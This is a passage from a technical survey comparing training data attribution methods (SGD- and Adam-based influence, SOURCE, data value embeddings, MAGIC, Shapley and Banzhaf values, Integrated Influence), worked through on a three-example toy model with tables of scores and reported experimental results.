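The ghost method needs the validation examples before training starts. That works when the goal is good performance on a known benchmark, but the method can't be used to explain an unexpected answer from a finished model. For such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints during training and computing approximate scores from them later. This reintroduces the errors of TracInCP, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which checkpoints to save.

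A more serious limit is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The derivation assumes SGD, but language models usually train with Adam or a close relative, and Wang and colleagues used one of these (AdamW) for their own experiments on the Pile. Adam keeps a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the parameter by

−η × m / (√v + ε)

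where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with large gradients and parameters with small ones therefore move by similar amounts. Suppose that the training and validation gradients are both 10 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, and that these are typical values. In the SGD dot product, the first parameter counts 10,000 times as much as the second. Under Adam it should count only about 100 times as much.

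When SGD formulas are used to score an Adam run, each score describes a hypothetical SGD step from a point the model reached. The scores are then no longer guaranteed to add up to the actual fall in loss, a guarantee that was one of the attractions of the Shapley approach. The accuracy checks above do not address this problem, because they compare the formulas with Shapley values for games that the paper defines with SGD steps. Wang and colleagues defend the substitution by pointing to their results, and the filtering experiment suggests that the scores keep some useful information.

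Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, measured the error directly by applying one-step Adam updates for individual examples and comparing the resulting changes in utility with the scores. SGD-based scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the true changes, while their own version for Adam exceeded 0.99. They also report a correlation of 0.11 for SGD-based scores, but this seems to come from comparing separate runs with the two optimisers, which produce different models. The 0.84 figure is the better measure of the error from using SGD-based scores for a single Adam step.

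They also claim that an example's value depends on the optimiser, because Shapley values from retraining with SGD and with Adam had a correlation of only 0.058. The claim is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it, because Wang and Jia found a rank correlation of about 0.04 between Shapley values from runs that differed only in the random seed. Without a comparison between two Adam runs, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the optimiser and how much from noise.

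The version for Adam treats the running averages from earlier steps as fixed and uses a linear approximation for the division by √v. An example's update is then linear in its own gradient again, so the ghost method still works. This version slowed GPT-2 training by about 5%, and its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the exact Adam formula.

Ding and colleagues also repeated the paraphrase test on a smaller model with about 1,000 training texts. When the validation text contained part of the original, the original's average rank was 3.4 with Adam-based scores and 166.4 with SGD-based ones. The SGD result is hard to reconcile with that of Wang and colleagues, whose SGD-based scores ranked the original first among 320,000 texts. Influence functions also ranked the originals poorly in the smaller test, at 140.8 on average, which suggests that something other than the optimiser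 made them hard to find.

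## Following one update's effect to the end of training

When SGD visited C, A and B one at a time with a learning rate of 0.5, the step on C lowered the validation loss by 1.875, but dropping that step and replaying the rest of the run raises the final loss by only 0.680. C's step moved θ to 1.5, and the steps on A and B then pulled it back to 0.375. Without C, θ would have stayed at 0 throughout. The immediate scores of A and B differed, at −0.656 and −0.539, but dropping either one lowers the final loss by 0.539. A's step moved θ twice as far as B's, and B's step then halved the difference A's step had made.

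The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect is the change in final loss from dropping one use of an example. Computing it exactly requires replaying training separately for every example at every step, so researchers estimate it with derivatives. These estimates are first-order because they linearise how a change in one update carries through all the later updates. TracIn is also first-order, but it linearises the validation loss over a single step.

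### SGD-influence

Suppose example i drops out of step s and everything else about the run stays the same. Write δ(t) for the gap between the parameters of the altered run and the original at step t. SGD would have moved the parameters by −η(s) times the example's gradient, so just after the step the gap is

δ(s+1) = η(s) × ∇ℓ_i(θ(s))

From then on both runs use the same batches, but they start each step from slightly different points and therefore compute slightly different gradients. To first order, the gradients differ by H_t δ(t), where H_t is the sum of the Hessians of the losses in batch t. Each step then changes the gap to

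δ(t+1) ≈ (I − η(t)H_t) × δ(t)

Following the gap to the end of training and multiplying it by the final validation gradient gives the score:

SGD-influence of i at step s = η(s) × ∇V(θ(T))ᵀ (I − η(T−1)H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η(s+1)H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ_i(θ(s))

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, by Wang, Song and colleagues, studies this effect and credits the formula to Hara and colleagues (2019).

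The factors in the middle show how much of the original change survives. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap along a direction with curvature 1 shrinks by 10% at each step, so about 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps. In a flat direction the gap never shrinks, and in a direction of negative curvature it grows. TracIn leaves out these factors and uses the validation gradient from step s instead of the one from the end of the run.

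In the two-step example, each gradient has a multiplier of 1/6 and the three Hessians add up to 3, so the second step multiplies any earlier gap by 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The final θ is 0.75 and the validation gradient there is −1.25. C's first update therefore scores (1/6) × (−1.25) × 0.5 × (−3) = 0.313. The full results are:

| | A (or B) | C |
|---|---|---|
| SGD-influence, first step | 0 | 0.313 |
| SGD-influence, second step | −0.104 | 0.521 |
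| SGD-influence, both steps | −0.104 | 0.833 |
| Exact replay without the example in either step | −0.101 | 1.219 |
| TracIn | −0.125 | 1.625 |

The estimate for A is close to the exact value, but the one for C is about a third too low. It predicts that θ would end at 0.083 without C, instead of the true value of 0, and it leaves out the curvature of the validation loss over this long move. Unlike TracIn scores, which approximately add up to the fall in loss, these scores sum to 0.625, while the loss fell by 1.219.

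### Longer training leads to influence scores

TracIn credits grew without limit when training continued after convergence. SGD-influence behaves differently, because the later steps wear away the effect of each early update:

| Steps | SGD-influence, A | Exact replay, A | SGD-influence, C | Exact replay, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.104 | −0.101 | 0.833 | 1.219 |
| 10 | −0.330 | −0.363 | 0.670 | 1.499 |
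| 100 | −0.333 | −0.375 | 0.667 | 1.500 |

The estimates settle at −1/3 and +2/3, which are the influence scores. The exact replays settle at the leave-one-out effects, −0.375 and +1.5.

The inverse Hessian in the influence formula comes from adding up the fading effects. Near the optimum, an example's gradient g and the Hessian H of the average loss barely change from step to step. An update made k steps before the end still contributes (η/n)(I − ηH)ᵏg to the gap. Summing over all k gives a geometric series:

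(η/n) × [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + ⋯] × g = (1/n) × H⁻¹g

In the example this is (1/6) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ⋯) = 1/3 of the gradient. The series converges only if the learning rate times the curvature lies strictly between 0 and 2 in every direction, so the argument fails for a network with flat directions, where the curvature is zero.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version that allows flat directions, random batches and many separate minima. Their proof makes six assumptions:

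- The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the chosen example are bounded, and neither changes abruptly as the parameters move.
- The learning rates shrink, but not too fast. Their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite, as with a rate proportional to 1/t.
- The parameters, and their derivative with respect to the example's weight, stay bounded during training.
- At any local minimum, the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions.
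- The nonzero curvatures at these minima do not come arbitrarily close to zero.
- Close to a minimum, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges quickly enough that its distance from the end point, summed over time, is finite.

If a run then converges to a local minimum, the derivative found by differentiating through every step approaches the influence function at that minimum plus a leftover term. This term lies entirely in the flat directions, can depend on the history of the run, and may never converge. For linear and logistic regression, it is zero throughout. If the run instead converges to a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some directions, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the derivative to diverge.

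They tested the theorem on a network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, predictions from unrolled differentiation correlated at about 0.9 with those from influence functions, and smaller learning rates gave better agreement. Almost none of the gradient of the network's output lay in the flat directions, so the leftover term hardly affected the predictions. These results are good support for the theorem in a small regression network trained to convergence. They are much weaker evidence about a language model that sees each document once and stops training while its loss is still falling, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

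### Scores for a distribution of models

Two runs with different seeds may end at different minima, and the influence function then takes a different value at each. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat this as useful information. To predict what retraining without an example would produce, they suggest the following procedure:

1. Train several models on the full data, with different seeds.
2. Shift each model's parameters by the change that its own derivative predicts for removing the example.
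3. Compare the outputs of the shifted models with those of the originals.

The shifted models are approximate draws from the distribution that retraining without the example would give. We can compare the shifted and original models by their averages, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other. On handwritten digits, as in the small regression task, ranking examples by the change in average picked out different examples than ranking by the change in variance, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes in variance.

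A second argument for the same use of influence functions doesn't refer to the steps of training. If trained models follow a Boltzmann distribution, the probability of a set of parameters falls exponentially as its loss rises. When this distribution is tightly concentrated on the lowest losses and the data changes slightly, the best way to turn the old distribution into the new one is to shift every model by its influence function. This result needs few assumptions about the shape of the loss, but models trained with SGD follow a Boltzmann distribution only roughly.

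The distributional view also changes how to interpret a poor match with leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is noisy but not broken, and that low correlations do not prove that a method has failed. Noise explains some of the poor matches but probably not all of them, since Bae and colleagues found correlations near zero even when they reused the original starting parameters.

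### Dividing the run into segments

Differentiating through training is computationally demanding because every step has its own Hessian. Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid storing these matrices by carrying the gap δ forward alongside the parameters during training, adding the example's gradient whenever the example appears in a batch. The time this takes is proportional to the number of steps. A single forward calculation gives the effect of one example or group on every possible query. Each example or group needs its own calculation, so the method is impractical for scoring a whole training set.

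SOURCE, which Bae, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024), avoids going through the steps one by one. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and the curvature as constant within each. The geometric series then has a simple sum. For a segment of K steps, an example with average gradient g contributes

(1/n) × [I − (I − ηH)ᴷ] × H⁻¹g

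to the gap at the end of the segment, and later segments shrink this contribution further.

In a strongly curved direction the bracket is close to 1 and the result matches the influence function, while in a nearly flat direction the length of training limits the contribution. With 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula multiplies the gradient by almost exactly 1 when the curvature is 1, as the inverse Hessian would. When the curvature is 0.001, it multiplies the gradient by about 10, whereas the inverse Hessian would multiply it by 1,000. Short training therefore acts like damping, except that the length of the run determines the strength, so it isn't chosen freely.

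Treating the two-step example as a single segment gives −0.078 for A and 0.859 for C, compared with −0.104 and 0.833 from the separate steps. A has the larger relative error because its gradient was 0 at the first step and 0.5 at the second, and averaging loses that difference. Using several segments reduces this kind of error, but Ilyas and Engstrom point out that such methods still only approximate the derivative through training.

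### Data value embeddings

Wang and colleagues observe that only one part of SGD-influence depends on the validation example, which is that example's gradient at the end of training. They compute the rest once for each use of each training example and call the result a data value embedding. The score for any validation example is then the dot product of its gradient with the stored embedding, so nobody has to choose the validation examples before training.

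To compute the embeddings, they replace the Hessian of each batch with the sum of the products of its gradients with themselves, Σ g gᵀ. The embedding of example i at step s becomes

e(s, i) = η(s)∇ℓ_i(θ(s)) − η(s) × Σ over later steps t and examples j in batch t of [∇ℓ_j(θ(t)) · ∇ℓ_i(θ(s))] × e(t, j)

This formula needs only the embeddings of later examples, so one sweep from the last training step to the first computes every embedding. It also shows how later data changes an example's influence. Suppose an early text about quantum computing is followed by many others with similar gradients. The later texts shrink its embedding, because the model could have learned the same things from them. The early text's influence lasts if it is one of very few on the subject.

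Wang and colleagues save memory by compressing the gradients with random projections and treating each layer separately. They compared their method's speed and storage with those of LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions, on a 410-million-parameter language model trained on 1% of the Pile. After training, their method computed embeddings for about 668 examples per second, while LoGRA, which has to pass all the training data through the finished model again, processed 42. Both methods stored about 170 gigabytes. The comparison covers only the work after training, and data value embeddings also require saving gradient information during the run.

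The test of accuracy was much smaller, using a small network trained on handwritten digits for three epochs (passes through the data) with plain SGD. Wang and colleagues removed examples from the last epoch only, or from all three, and replayed the run. In both cases, the embedding scores had a high rank correlation with the true effects, while influence functions correlated only weakly. The experiment supports the method for SGD, the optimiser it assumes, but doesn't test how accurate the method remains after heavy compression in a large model trained with Adam.

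The curvature approximation is another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues call it a generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, but it uses the gradients on the actual labels. For the cross-entropy loss, it matches the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix on average only if the labels follow the model's predicted probabilities. For other losses, the two can differ greatly. At the second step of the three-example run, the squared gradients add up to 6.75, but the true curvature is 3. Using 6.75 instead of 3 would change the factor applied to C's first update from 0.5 to −0.125, and C's score for that update from +0.313 to −0.078.

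In the 410-million-parameter model, texts from the first moments of training had very high average influence on the final loss. Average influence was low for texts from a long early-to-middle stretch, then rose steadily towards the end. These scores were divided by the learning rate to make the stages comparable. Wang and colleagues explain the early peak by the large gradients at the start, which set the course for the rest of training. Texts from the middle lose much of their influence because so much similar data follows them.

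This can give surprising results for a single text. In another experiment, GPT-2 was trained on encyclopaedia articles, and the query was a copy of a training text about a military video game. After the first epoch, a text on the history of war scored higher than the identical text, which scored highest only after the second and third epochs.

### MAGIC: the exact derivative

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, uses no approximation to the curvature. It works backwards through a recorded run, one query at a time:

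1. Start with the gradient of the validation loss at the finished model.
2. Go back one step and restore the parameters and batch from that point.
3. Calculate how the final loss responds to the weight of each example in the batch.
4. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the parameters before the step, and return to step 2.

In the two-step example, the starting gradient is −1.25, which gives C a score of 0.521 for the second step. Going back through that step multiplies the gradient by 0.5, to −0.625, which gives C a score of 0.313 for the first step. One backward pass therefore scores all training examples for one query, while the forward calculation scores one example for all queries. With Adam, the backward pass also goes through the two running averages, so the method doesn't need to approximate Adam as SGD.

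Saving every intermediate state of a large model would take too much space. For a training run of T steps, MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which keeps only a number of states proportional to log(T) and recomputes the others as needed. In theory this takes about T + T log(T) training steps. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom say each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. With one query on CIFAR-10, TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, but the compute they use stays roughly constant as queries are added, while MAGIC's grows in proportion to the number of queries.

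They tested the scores by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed and data order. With 1% removed, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, while the best competing method reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the LDS was 0.97, and the competing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions also had the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude.

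The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, because they were designed to predict the average result over many seeds and this test uses only one. Still, 0.96 and 0.97 are impressive results, and they show that a simple sum of scores can describe how a real network responds to losing 1% of its data.

MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but not the effect of removal. For the three-example model, it gives the same −0.104 and 0.833 as SGD-influence, so it underestimates the effect of removing C by the same amount. In the real networks, its estimates also became less accurate as the share of training data removed grew towards 20%.

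*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten seeds and 500 queries. MAGIC's LDS was 0.909 with 1% of the data removed and 0.778 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, the LDS stayed above 0.99 at both removal levels. Fine-tuning usually changes a model less than training from scratch does, which may be why the linear prediction worked so well there.

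Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the cost for many queries. A backward pass can start from any weighted combination of query gradients, and it then returns the same combination of their scores. Their method SPELL chooses a limited number of combinations and estimates the individual scores from the results. (A companion method, MAGE, aims for the smallest total error in the scores, which favours queries with large scores. SPELL gives each query equal importance.) With 1% of the data removed, the LDS over 500 queries was:

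| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.335 | 0.393 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.909 | 0.995 |

SPELL did better than random combinations, which reached 0.246 and 0.319 with 50 passes. But cutting the computation tenfold loses more than half of the accuracy, so near-perfect scores for hundreds of separate queries still require a lot of compute.

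MAGIC also requires what Ilyas and Engstrom call smoothness, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only a little. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom argue that no method that adds up scores can then predict the effect of removing data well. One can often find a smooth variant, though this may take some work. A simpler remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out the data from those steps. A lack of smoothness may also help explain why older methods so often failed to match retraining with a fixed seed.

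### Where the errors come from

Like TracIn, most of these approximations assume SGD. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for models trained with AdamW. They sorted the errors into three levels. Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match the training procedure, for example its optimiser or learning rate schedule. Algorithm errors come from approximations such as linearisation. System errors come from rounding and small random variations in graphics processors, and they affect even a true replay.

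Deng and colleagues derive AdamW-influence to remove the largest configuration error. Dropping an example under SGD shifts only the parameters, but under AdamW it also changes both running averages, which affect later updates. AdamW-influence therefore tracks three gaps throughout the run, one for the parameters and one for each average, which takes about three times as much computation and working memory.

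They dropped individual examples from single steps of AdamW runs, replayed the runs, and compared the true effects with both sets of scores. Their version of SGD-influence is the efficient one from Wang and colleagues. The rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they report for each model were:

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
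| Small network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimiser helped in every case. The gains for GPT-2 are the most convincing, because the correlation went from weak to strong at all three learning rates tested. The largest relative gain, 500%, was for the convolutional network at the highest learning rate, where both scores are nearly useless.

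The learning rate often mattered more than the optimiser. A larger rate makes each step longer and the straight-line approximation worse. Errors also add up over the remaining steps. For both digit networks, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly when the batch came near the end of training, whatever the learning rate, and less well the earlier the batch appeared. This is why Deng and colleagues favour a short look-ahead when they use the scores to select training data.

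Wang and colleagues had proved that, under certain assumptions, the error stays bounded however long training lasts. The two results are consistent because the bound requires the maximum learning rate to shrink in proportion to 1/√T as the run length T grows.

The high correlations at low learning rates are less reassuring than they look, because the effect of one example is much easier to predict when training has barely changed the network. AdamW usually moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate in one step. The digit networks trained for fewer than 100 steps, so at a rate of 10⁻⁵ each parameter could move by only about 0.001.

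Deng and colleagues say that linearisation causes most of the error that remains after matching the optimiser. Their measurements do not quite establish this, because AdamW-influence also approximates the curvature with squared gradients, and the measured error includes the effects of both approximations. MAGIC's results suggest that the curvature approximation could account for a good part of the error, since MAGIC also linearises but computes the curvature terms exactly. But the tests differ too much to settle the matter, because MAGIC's predictions concern random groups of examples and smooth training procedures, while Deng and colleagues dropped single examples from single steps.

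The paper also gives a formula that estimates the error for each example without any replay. The formula combines the learning rate with the size of the gap at each step, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error on the digit networks. A user could apply it to find the least reliable scores, though nobody has yet checked it on a language model.

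## How the scores are related and where they disagree

In the three-example model, every method scores C above A and B. The methods disagree about how much C helped and whether A and B did any harm:

| Score | A (or B) | C | Sum | Training it looks at | Does later training respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.375 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Full set, with and without the example | Yes |
| Influence function | −0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | Full set, at the optimum | Yes, to first order |
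| Shapley | −0.0625 | 1.625 | 1.5 | Every subset, each size weighted equally | Yes |
| Banzhaf | 0 | 1.6875 | 1.6875 | Every subset, each weighted equally | Yes |
| TracIn, 2 steps | −0.125 | 1.625 | 1.375 | Each step of one run | No |
| SGD-influence, 2 steps | −0.104 | 0.833 | 0.625 | Each step of one run | Yes, to first order |
| TracIn, 1,000 steps | −166.444 | 334.556 | 1.667 | Each step of one run | No |

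The influence function measures the slope at a data weight of 1, while leave-one-out measures the total change as the weight falls from 1 to 0. For C, the slope steepens from 0.667 to 3 over that range.

Shapley and Banzhaf values also average over smaller training sets, including the one where A helps because C is the only other example.

TracIn and SGD-influence cover the same two training steps, but only SGD-influence accounts for what happens after an update. It gives C's first update a score of 0.313, compared with 1 under TracIn, because the second step halves the movement that update caused and the validation gradient shrinks from −2 to −1.25.

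### The multilinear extension

Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values are all derivatives of one function. Owen (1972) introduced it for games in general in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*. Suppose that each example j joins the training set independently with probability x_j. The expected utility is then

f(x) = Σ over all sets S of [product of x_j for j in S] × [product of (1 − x_j) for j not in S] × U(S)

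When every probability is 0 or 1, only one subset is possible, and f equals that subset's utility. The function f is linear in each probability separately, so its derivative with respect to x_i is the expected utility with i minus the expected utility without it. This difference is i's expected marginal contribution to a random subset of the others.

Now give all the examples the same probability t:

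- At t = 1 all the others are present, and the derivative is the leave-one-out effect.
- At t = ½ every subset of the others is equally likely, and the derivative is the Banzhaf value.
- The average of the derivative as t runs from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a short proof of the last point in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*. If t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the number of other examples in the random set is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1, which gives the Shapley weights.

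For the three-example model, write a, b and c for the three probabilities. The table of utilities gives

f = c × [1.5 + 0.375(a + b) − 0.75ab]

The derivative with respect to a is c × (0.375 − 0.75b). Setting b and c to t turns this into

0.375t − 0.75t²

At t = 1 the derivative is −0.375, which is A's leave-one-out effect. At t = ½ it is 0, A's Banzhaf value. Its average from 0 to 1 is 0.375/2 − 0.75/3 = −0.0625, A's Shapley value. The derivative is positive below t = ½ and negative above it, so A helps when data is scarce and hurts when it is plentiful. Beta Shapley is a weighted average of the derivative over t. Beta(4, 1) puts most of its weight on small t, which is why it was the only semivalue in the earlier comparison that was positive for A.

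The extension also shows why Shapley values add up to the total utility. When all the probabilities rise together, the rate of change of f is the sum of the separate derivatives. Integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives f at the full set minus f at the empty set. The derivatives at a single value of t need not add up to this difference.

In a real network, the derivative can be close to zero over much of the range. Lin and colleagues trained models on random subsets of a version of CIFAR-10 poisoned with examples meant to cause a particular mistake, and measured the score each model gave to the wrong answer. Removing up to half of the data at random did not affect this score, which changed when between 10% and 50% of the data was present. Leave-one-out effects are almost zero here, although some of the examples must have caused the mistake. The Banzhaf value uses t = ½, the edge of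 the range where the score changes. Lin and colleagues average over a grid of probabilities because nobody knows in advance where the score will change.

### Weighted training

Influence functions do not fit on this curve because they extend the utility to fractional data with data weights instead of inclusion probabilities. A data weight of one half means training one model in which the example's loss counts half, while a probability of one half means averaging the results of models trained with the example and models trained without it. Chen and colleagues use data weights to define attribution, treating the model's output as a function of all the weights and the scores as its derivatives.

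The two extensions agree when every example is fully in or fully out, but they can differ when an example is partly included. If A and B are always included and C is included with probability ½, the expected utility is 0.75. If C instead has a weight of ½, the estimate is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6 and the utility is 1.02. The slopes at the full training set also differ, at 1.5 with respect to C's probability and 0.667 with respect to its weight.

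The influence score and the leave-one-out effect can even differ in sign. Suppose the training set is only A and C. The estimate is then 1.5, and more weight on A would pull it further below the validation point of 2. A's influence score is ½ × (−0.5) × 1.5 = −0.375. But removing A moves the estimate to 3 and raises the validation loss from 0.125 to 0.5, so its leave-one-out effect is +0.375. The best change is to reduce A's weight from 1 to ½, which puts the estimate exactly at 2. The influence score is therefore useful for adjusting A's weight slightly, but not for deciding whether to delete A.

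Averaging influence scores as all the weights rise together from 0 to 1 does not recover Shapley values. Scaling every weight by the same factor doesn't move the optimum, so the estimate is 1 at every common weight t above 0. The scores at t are −1/(3t) for A and 2/(3t) for C. Across all the examples, the scores sum to zero at every such t, and the averages for A and C are infinite. The whole gain of 1.5 comes from the jump between no data and any data, which derivatives along the path do not measure. A penalty on large parameters would smooth out the jump, but the scores would then depend on the strength of the penalty.

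### Paths from a chosen baseline

A path can avoid this problem by starting from a different dataset. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) keep all the inputs and change only the labels, the correct answers attached to them. They begin with a baseline set of labels, move gradually to the real ones, and credit each example with the changes in loss that its own label causes. With positive scores for helpful examples, the formula is

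score of i = ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∇V(θ(t))ᵀ H(t)⁻¹ J_i(t) × (rate of change of label i) dt

Here θ(t) is the optimum for the labels at point t, H(t) is the Hessian there, and J_i(t) describes how the average training gradient changes with label i. The scores sum to the loss under the baseline labels minus the loss under the real ones.

They object that existing methods consider only small changes to the current dataset. In one of their examples, a fitted curve passes through a training point that has a close neighbour on each side. Removing the point leaves the curve unchanged, so leave-one-out gives it a score of zero for a nearby prediction, although the three points together determine that prediction.

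For squared error, the influence function equals a one-step version of Integrated Influence whose baseline replaces each label with the trained model's prediction. If the model fits an example perfectly, the baseline leaves its label unchanged, so the example scores zero.

In the three-example model, the values 0, 0 and 3 act as labels. Giving all three examples the same baseline label leads to these scores:

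| Baseline label | A (or B) | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.667 | 2.667 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.208 | 1.042 | 0.625 |
| 1 (the model's prediction) | −0.333 | 0.667 | 0 |

A helps if the alternative was a label of −1 and does harm if the alternative was 0.5. Both answers are correct for their own baselines, so the choice needs a reason. Yang and colleagues choose theirs by making the model partly forget the validation example. They find parameters that minimise

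−V(θ) + λ × (training loss)

and use the resulting model's predictions as baseline labels. In the small example, values of 1.5, 2 and 3 for λ produce the baselines −1, 0 and 0.5, so a technical setting decides the sign of A's score. For large networks, they run only a few epochs of this forgetting, which makes the number of epochs another such setting. They also use two different baselines for one image when they list the training images that most helped and most harmed its classification, so the two lists answer different questions.

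Integrated Influence's gain in accuracy depends on the data. For linear regressions on 100 synthetic examples with little noise in the training labels, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.859 for Integrated Influence and 0.856 for influence functions. With noisy training labels and clean test labels, the scores were 0.768 and 0.423. For a small network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits, Integrated Influence scored 0.164, TracIn 0.138, TRAK 0.112 and influence functions 0.104. All four are weak predictors in that test. Integrated Influence may still suit someone with a particular alternative set of labels in mind, who can use it to answer a question that the other scores do not address.

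### Many data owners

Some differences between the scores may shrink when datasets are large. In *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026) study how one data owner's Shapley value changes as more owners join. They keep that owner's dataset fixed and draw the other owners independently from a common population. They also assume the utility is a smooth function of the pooled data's empirical distribution, meaning the proportions in which different examples occur.

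Let owner i have n_i examples and the other owners n̄ on average. The argument then goes as follows:

1. When k other owners are present, they hold about k × n̄ examples, so owner i's data makes up a share of about n_i/(k × n̄).
2. If k is large, the others' pooled data closely resembles the population. Adding owner i shifts the mixture slightly, and the utility changes by about that share times a constant c_i.
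3. The Shapley value gives each k from 0 to I − 1 equal weight, where I is the number of owners. Averaging 1/k over these sizes gives H_(I−1)/I, where H_(I−1) = 1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/(I − 1) is roughly log I.

The result is

Shapley value of i ≈ n_i × c_i × H_(I−1) / (I × n̄)

with an average error of order 1/I. If c_i is not zero, the value itself shrinks more slowly, like log I / I.

Tamine and colleagues call c_i the first-order signal. It is a directional derivative, the rate at which the utility would change if one started mixing owner i's data into the population. This is close to the original meaning of an influence function in robust statistics. If the population is two-thirds zeros and one-third threes, as in the three-example model, the signal is −1 for a zero and 2 for a three, which are the influence scores multiplied by the number of examples.

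The small model satisfies the smoothness assumption over the range of its data, because the mean depends only on the proportions of zeros and threes. Copying the whole dataset 10, 100 and 10,000 times therefore gives a simple check of the formula:

| Number of examples | A, exact | A, formula | C, exact | C, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.0625 | −0.5 | 1.625 | 1 |
| 30 | −0.0617 | −0.1321 | 0.2735 | 0.2641 |
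| 300 | −0.0133 | −0.0209 | 0.0416 | 0.0419 |
| 30,000 | −0.000285 | −0.000363 | 0.000721 | 0.000726 |

The formula soon becomes accurate for C, but for A it is still 27% too large with 30,000 examples. The relative error shrinks only like 1/log I, so the "many owners" condition can require a very large number of owners.

Part of the error arises because Shapley values must add up to the total utility. The signals, weighted by dataset size, average to zero over the population, so the formula's values nearly cancel when summed. The total has to come from the remaining terms of order 1/I. With 300 examples, each exact value is an equal share of the total, 1.5/300 = 0.005, plus a part that sums to zero over the dataset. That part is −0.0183 for A and 0.0366 for C.

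The same reasoning applies to other semivalues. For n single examples, the leave-one-out effect is about c_i/n, because the other n − 1 are present. The Banzhaf value is about 2c_i/n, because about half of them are present. The Shapley value is about c_i × log n / n, because it includes small sets in which one example makes a large difference. Under these assumptions, the three methods rank examples with different signals in the same order when n is large enough, although the sizes of their scores differ.

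In a related result, Jia and colleagues had proved that if removing one of N examples changes the loss by at most C/N, no two Shapley values differ by more than 2C(1 + log(N − 1))/(N − 1). They concluded that dividing the total equally among the examples approximates the Shapley values fairly well. The total error may be small enough, but an equal division can't rank the examples, and for large N the differences the bound allows, of order log N / N, exceed the equal share, of order 1/N.

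The shrinking scale also makes estimation harder. With 1,000 owners, log I / I is about 0.007, so an error of 0.01 would be larger than a typical value. Tamine and colleagues' worst-case guarantee of a small relative error with permutation sampling requires many more than I²/(log I)² shuffles, which is about 21,000 for 1,000 owners. The sampling converged faster in their experiment.

The setup covers single examples, since each owner can hold just one. It fits deep networks less well because it assumes that utility depends only on the proportions of the data. Duplicating the whole dataset would leave such a utility unchanged, but a network that makes one pass over the data would train for twice as many steps, which could change its performance.

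Smoothness also rules out cases where a rare example matters a lot. Suppose the utility is 1 if the training data includes a certain fact and 0 otherwise, and only one document states the fact. That document's Shapley value is 1 however many other owners join, so it never shrinks like log I / I. The utility has no directional derivative where the fact's share of the data is zero, because it jumps as soon as the share rises above zero. Attribution is often most interesting for facts like this, which a network may memorise from a few documents.

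Tamine and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't cover many utilities that come from complex training procedures. Their experiment used up to 3,500 simulated owners and an artificial smooth utility instead of a trained model. They aligned the utility with the chosen owner's data to give it a clear signal. The theorem is good evidence about simple statistical estimates from large samples, but its application to neural networks is a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested.

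### Totals, copies and starting points

The scores also have different formal properties:

| Score | The scores sum to | Data order and random seed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | No fixed total | Matter through retraining | None |
| Shapley | Total utility | Matter through retraining | The model with no data |
| Banzhaf | No fixed total | Matter through retraining | The model with no data, with very little weight |
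| Influence function | 0 at an unregularised optimum | Matter only through the finished model | The model's own predictions, for squared error |
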